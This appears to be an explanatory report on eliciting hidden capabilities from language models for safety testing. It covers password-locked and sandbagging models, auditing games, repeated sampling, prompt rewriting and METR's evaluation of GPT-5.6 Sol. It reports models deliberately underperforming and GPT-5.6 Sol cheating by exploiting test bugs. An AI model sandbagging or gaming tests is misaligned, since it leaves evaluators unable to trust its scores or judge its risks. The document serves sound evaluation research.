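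Adamczewski and Bloom also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. Counting these, the model resolved five conjectures, two of them by disproof. One of the two was a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". The model disproved the other in all six attempts. An instruction to assume that an affirmative proof exists would have misdirected the model on both.

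The benchmark also contains three conjectures about the number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a color. They give the answer as exactly 5, 6 and 7 respectively, so at least two of them are false. Anyone who added "a complete affirmative proof exists" to all 68 tasks would be wrong about at least four.

The 3% comes from one attempt by a model from August 2026 and is not a lasting limit. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

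Results on easier conjectures give a rough estimate of how much it helps to know in advance that a conjecture is true. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on less prominent conjectures about integer sequences, again allowing either a proof or a disproof. The best model resolved 44% of a sample of 100 with a budget of $200 per conjecture. A more elaborate agent with a longer, more opinionated system prompt did no better than a simple one. The success rate rose by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, so doubling the budget should add about 3 points.

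Suppose a model divides its effort equally between proving and disproving, and that true and false conjectures are equally hard to resolve. Telling it correctly that a conjecture is true then lets it spend twice as much on the proof, which raises its success rate from 44% to about 47%. Telling it wrongly reduces its chance of success to zero. If 70% of the conjectures are true, a model that always assumes a proof exists would resolve 33% of them, compared with 44% for one that considers both possibilities. **Once software keeps the model working, the assumption pays only if more than about 94% of the conjectures are true.**

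## Testing what a model can do

Developers and governments test language models partly to find out whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon. If a test fails to bring out an ability the model has, the developer may release a dangerous model believing it is harmless. Testers therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, and telling the model that it is an expert is about the easiest method to try.

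*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would respond well under some reasonable prompt that does not itself supply the skill. To test whether a model can translate French words into English, for example, a prompt may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary.

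One good prompt can prove that a model has an ability, but failed prompts can't prove that it lacks the ability, because somebody may still find a better prompt.

### Three reasons for a low score

A model may score low because it lacks the skill. No wording will help then, although further training might.

A model may also have the skill but rarely use it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) gives the example of asking a clarifying question when a request is vague. Models usually answer straight away. Larger models do this too, so the paper attributes it to a habit from post-training. A prompt made Qwen3.5-27B ask more often but no more efficiently, while further training improved both.

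Finally, a model may have a skill but use it only under conditions that the prompt does not create. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who wrote like one of those users would have underestimated those models.

An expert prompt can leave the score unchanged in all of these cases. When the skill is rare, even perfect conditioning on success may do little. In the earlier example of a good approach that turned up 1% of the time, one round of conditioning raised overall success from 30.6% to 31.8%. A 200-question test has a standard error of about 3 points at that level, so it would probably not detect the gain. The score also stays the same if the model was already using the skill fully. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence both for and against a hidden ability, especially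 since expert personas seldom change accuracy much.

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test method usually brings out that ability in models that have it. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and an expert prompt would bring it out 20% of the time if the model has it. If the prompt fails, the probability that the model has the ability falls only to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. If a method that works 95% of the time fails, the probability falls to 5%. To measure how often a method works, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know.

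### Models trained to withhold an ability

Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then measure how much of the hidden ability each method recovered without the password.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the missing performance. For tasks that need long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough. One worked solution cannot teach a model to program, so a large gain from one is strong evidence that the model already had the skill. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information.

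Poor demonstrations were less useful. Models fine-tuned on answers from the weaker Llama-7B performed better than Llama-7B but worse than they did with the password, regardless of the number of demonstrations. This could seriously limit tests of a model that is better than any person available to write the demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

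The next large comparison was *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning did so in programming. Le and colleagues also tested eleven password-locked models on multiple-choice questions, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy.

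Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, using four models released alongside *The Elicitation Game*. Two had an ordinary password lock, and two had a harder lock that also changes the model's internal activations when the password is missing. The table shows accuracy without the password.

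| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, instruction-trained | Harder lock, base model | Harder lock, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words of the answer supplied | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

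Both kinds of prompting beat fine-tuning on the ordinary locks, probably because the fine-tuning used too few demonstrations. Niyigaba and colleagues used between 4 and 16 in related experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points in one case. A tester who fine-tuned once on a handful of examples could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

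The method in the top row of the table is close to a success claim. The tester begins the model's answer with a short phrase that commits it to answering correctly. On the ordinary locks, this worked about as well as five worked examples. A claim of correctness can evidently matter a great deal when training has made an ability depend on the prompt.

Even a failed attempt at fine-tuning does not prove that an ability is absent. Le and colleagues built their own model with the harder lock. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap, but with the password, the model performed almost as well as it had before they locked it.

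Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested elicitation under more realistic conditions. One team trained five models, some of which withheld abilities on certain tests, and a second team investigated them without knowing which ones did. The second team tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses. Prompting was unreliable because different models responded to different prompts, and some unrelated prompts raised the scores of ordinary models as much as any prompt raised the scores of models that were withholding an ability.

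Training on a single correct demonstration from the test restored full performance in every model that had been withholding an ability. Training on demonstrations from a different test, where the model was not withholding anything, did not restore it. Training on the single demonstration sometimes raised the scores of ordinary models too, so a higher score is not enough to identify a model that withholds. The increase is still useful to a tester who only wants to know what a model can do.

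These recovery rates may all be too optimistic for abilities that nobody deliberately hid. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models were trained to perform the skill when given the password, which may have made it easier to recover. A model could also underperform deliberately, which is another reason not to treat a low score as proof of inability.

### What each method adds

A success claim adds no information about how to solve the problem, apart from the hint that a solution exists. It can only change which of the model's existing behaviors appears.

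Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like, including its format and level of detail, but their effect depends on the model. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that they had simply instructed to answer wrongly. Five correct examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Fine-tuning on four demonstrations raised Qwen's accuracy to 64% and Mistral's to 68%.

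Tools can add abilities that the model lacks. A model that often makes mistakes when multiplying two 20-digit numbers can get the right answer every time by running a program. The test then measures the model together with its tools, which is appropriate if users will have the same tools. Software that runs the model repeatedly, stores its notes and checks its work also adds persistence and memory. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt contained instructions to do much of this.

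Fine-tuning changes the model, so it can teach a skill as well as reveal one. Rapid improvement after a few demonstrations suggests that the model already had the skill, while slow improvement over thousands suggests that it is learning. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning cannot replace testing the model with tools, because it does not show how much the tools would improve its performance.

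### Rare skills and repeated sampling

Drawing many answers to the same problem separates a skill that the model rarely uses from one that the prompt never brings out. If each answer shows the skill with probability $p$, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ answers is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a skill appears in 1% of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 95% with 300 samples (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) and about 18% with 20. If it appears in 0.1% of answers, the chance is about 26% even with 300 samples.

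If a model answers a problem 300 times under one prompt and never shows the skill, a tester can be 95% confident that the skill appears in no more than about 1% of the model's answers to that problem under that prompt. The rate could be much higher under a different prompt.

The tester also needs to know whether the 1% success rate applies to each problem or is an average over many. A model that always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others has an average success rate of 1%. If the tester draws 300 answers from this model to one randomly chosen problem, there is a 99% chance that none will be correct. One answer to each of 300 problems would probably include a few successes.

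Repeated sampling requires an accurate checker. Suppose a model has no skill, but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers. The tester still has a 95% chance of seeing at least one apparent success in 300 samples. Whether a rare skill matters in practice also depends on checking. A programmer can run each attempt until one works, so a 1% success rate may be enough, but somebody following medical advice can't safely try 300 versions.

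### Restating the problem

A tester can also rewrite the question itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, tested this on eight models using problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Some rewrites split the problem into smaller goals, some removed surface detail, and some recast it as a different kind of task, such as verification or planning. Every rewrite had to preserve the meaning and the correct answer, and the model that wrote it never saw the answer.

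In one programming task, GPT-4o-mini had to add a tuple (a fixed group of values) to a list. It altered the original list and failed the test. When the task was rewritten as a question about what the list should look like afterward, the model returned a new list and passed.

Zhang and colleagues used 1,064 problems to learn which rewrites suit which problems, then tested the resulting rule on another 1,064. How much a rewrite helps depends almost entirely on how it is chosen.

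| How the rewrite is chosen | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best version of each problem, picked after grading | +27.6 points |
| Rule learned on the first set of problems | +11.0 points |
| At random | +0.8 points |
| By a language model without the rule | −5.6 points |

The top figure covers every problem in the first set. The other figures cover only the problems in the second set that each method selected for rewriting, slightly under a fifth of the total. Over the whole second set, the rule gained about 2 points.

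Nobody could obtain the 27.6-point gain in practice, because picking the best version requires knowing the answer. Some of the gain also comes from having more attempts. Zhang and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o-mini, which solved 43.7% of the original problems. It solved 54.8% at least once in six attempts, 60.3% when they counted the best result from the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% when they counted the best result from the original and the structured rewrites. The structure therefore seems to help beyond the extra attempts.

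Guessing may still explain part of the difference. Six independent guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 82% of the time. If a model gives the same wrong answer whenever the wording is the same, but structured rewrites make its answers vary, the best-version score will rise even if the rewrites don't improve its reasoning.

The 11-point gain avoids this problem because Zhang and colleagues fixed the rule before testing it on new problems. The gain is an average over eight models. Two older Llama models gained 31 and 17 points, while the other six gained an average of 6.6. Restating a problem can therefore bring out some ability that the original wording did not, but a tester has to match the rewrite to the problem. Asking a model to pick whatever rewrite looked best made results worse.

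### The best of many prompts

Testers often try many prompts and report the highest score, as Khan and colleagues did with expert roles. This favors prompts that scored well by chance, just as imitating the most successful episodes favors lucky ones.

Suppose a tester tries 20 equally good prompts on 200 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 50%. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 3.54 \text{ percentage points}$$

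The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore score about 1.87 × 3.54 = 6.6 points above its true score, or 56.6%, although it is no better than the others.

If all the prompts get the same 200 questions, the errors in their scores will be correlated and the inflation will be smaller. A correlation of 0.75 cuts the inflation by half, to 3.3 points.

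The remedy is a held-out set of questions that played no part in choosing the prompt. The tester picks the highest-scoring prompt on one set and then scores it once on the held-out set, where its expected score is 50% again. The held-out set needs about 1,060 questions for a 95% margin of error of 3 points either way, which is how Zhang and colleagues chose the size of their two sets. If the tester adjusts the prompt after seeing the result, those questions are no longer held out.

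In safety testing, overestimating a model is usually less dangerous than underestimating it, but an inflated score can still mislead anyone comparing models. If a company tries 20 prompts on its new model and one on an equally good old model, the new model will appear 6.6 points better.

The best prompt for one model may also be wrong for the next. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), a prompt that put extra constraints on the model's reasoning scored 97% with GPT-4o on 100 problems, compared with 93% for a plain request to reason step by step. With GPT-5 on the full benchmark, it scored 2.4 points lower than the plain request. A tester who reuses an older model's best prompt may therefore underestimate a new model.

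### How evaluators tested GPT-5.6

METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in 2026 to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task did not allow, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

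| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, relying partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

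METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. So a prompt insisting that the model will succeed could raise its score by encouraging it to cheat, and a tester who compared prompts by score alone would then choose the one that caused the most cheating.

OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software, and a "railfree" version of the model without the usual guardrails. These help a tester tell whether a model failed, refused or cheated. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

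In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports testing the model with several elicitation methods, including different prompts and supporting software. It still calls the results a lower bound, because further prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might reveal more capability. It also plots scores against reasoning effort instead of giving a single number, so readers can see whether performance was still rising at the highest effort tested.

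How refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. OpenAI uses a score of 80% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge as a warning level. The earlier GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 83.8% when they counted as right. The higher figure is generous, since the model might have answered some of the refused questions incorrectly, but the lower one counts unwillingness as inability.

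Another test in the system card illustrates how much a true statement about a problem could raise a model's score without increasing its knowledge of biology. The model has to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target. Exactly one does, but the model isn't told this. OpenAI gives the model four attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If the model were told that exactly one protein binds, random guessing would find it at least once in four attempts 59% of the time, well above OpenAI's 30% warning level.

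Official guidance on testing models now covers more than prompting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Companies that sign the code must use elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the model's expected use. The code's examples of elicitation include extra computing time, tools, supporting software, fine-tuning and prompt engineering. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also recommends testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

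### A procedure for evaluators

1. Before testing, write down what will count as having the ability, which methods you will try, and how much computing each may use.
2. Divide the questions into two sets. Choose prompts, worked examples and restatements on the first set, and use the second only for the final score.
3. Compare any expert persona or success claim with a plain prompt and with irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text helps just as much, the claim is not the cause.
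4. Give the model the tools and time that a capable user would have, and raise the budget until the score levels off or the money runs out.
5. Where a reliable checker exists, draw many answers to each problem. Report the success rate per attempt as well as the share of problems solved at least once.
6. If the score stays low, fine-tune on a few correct demonstrations from the first set, then on a few hundred. Try the same method on a model with a known hidden ability to see how often it works.
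7. Read a sample of the transcripts for refusals, cheating and grading errors, and show how the score changes when you count them differently.
8. If the ability never appears, report that these methods did not find it within this budget, and give the highest success rate that the number of samples cannot rule out.
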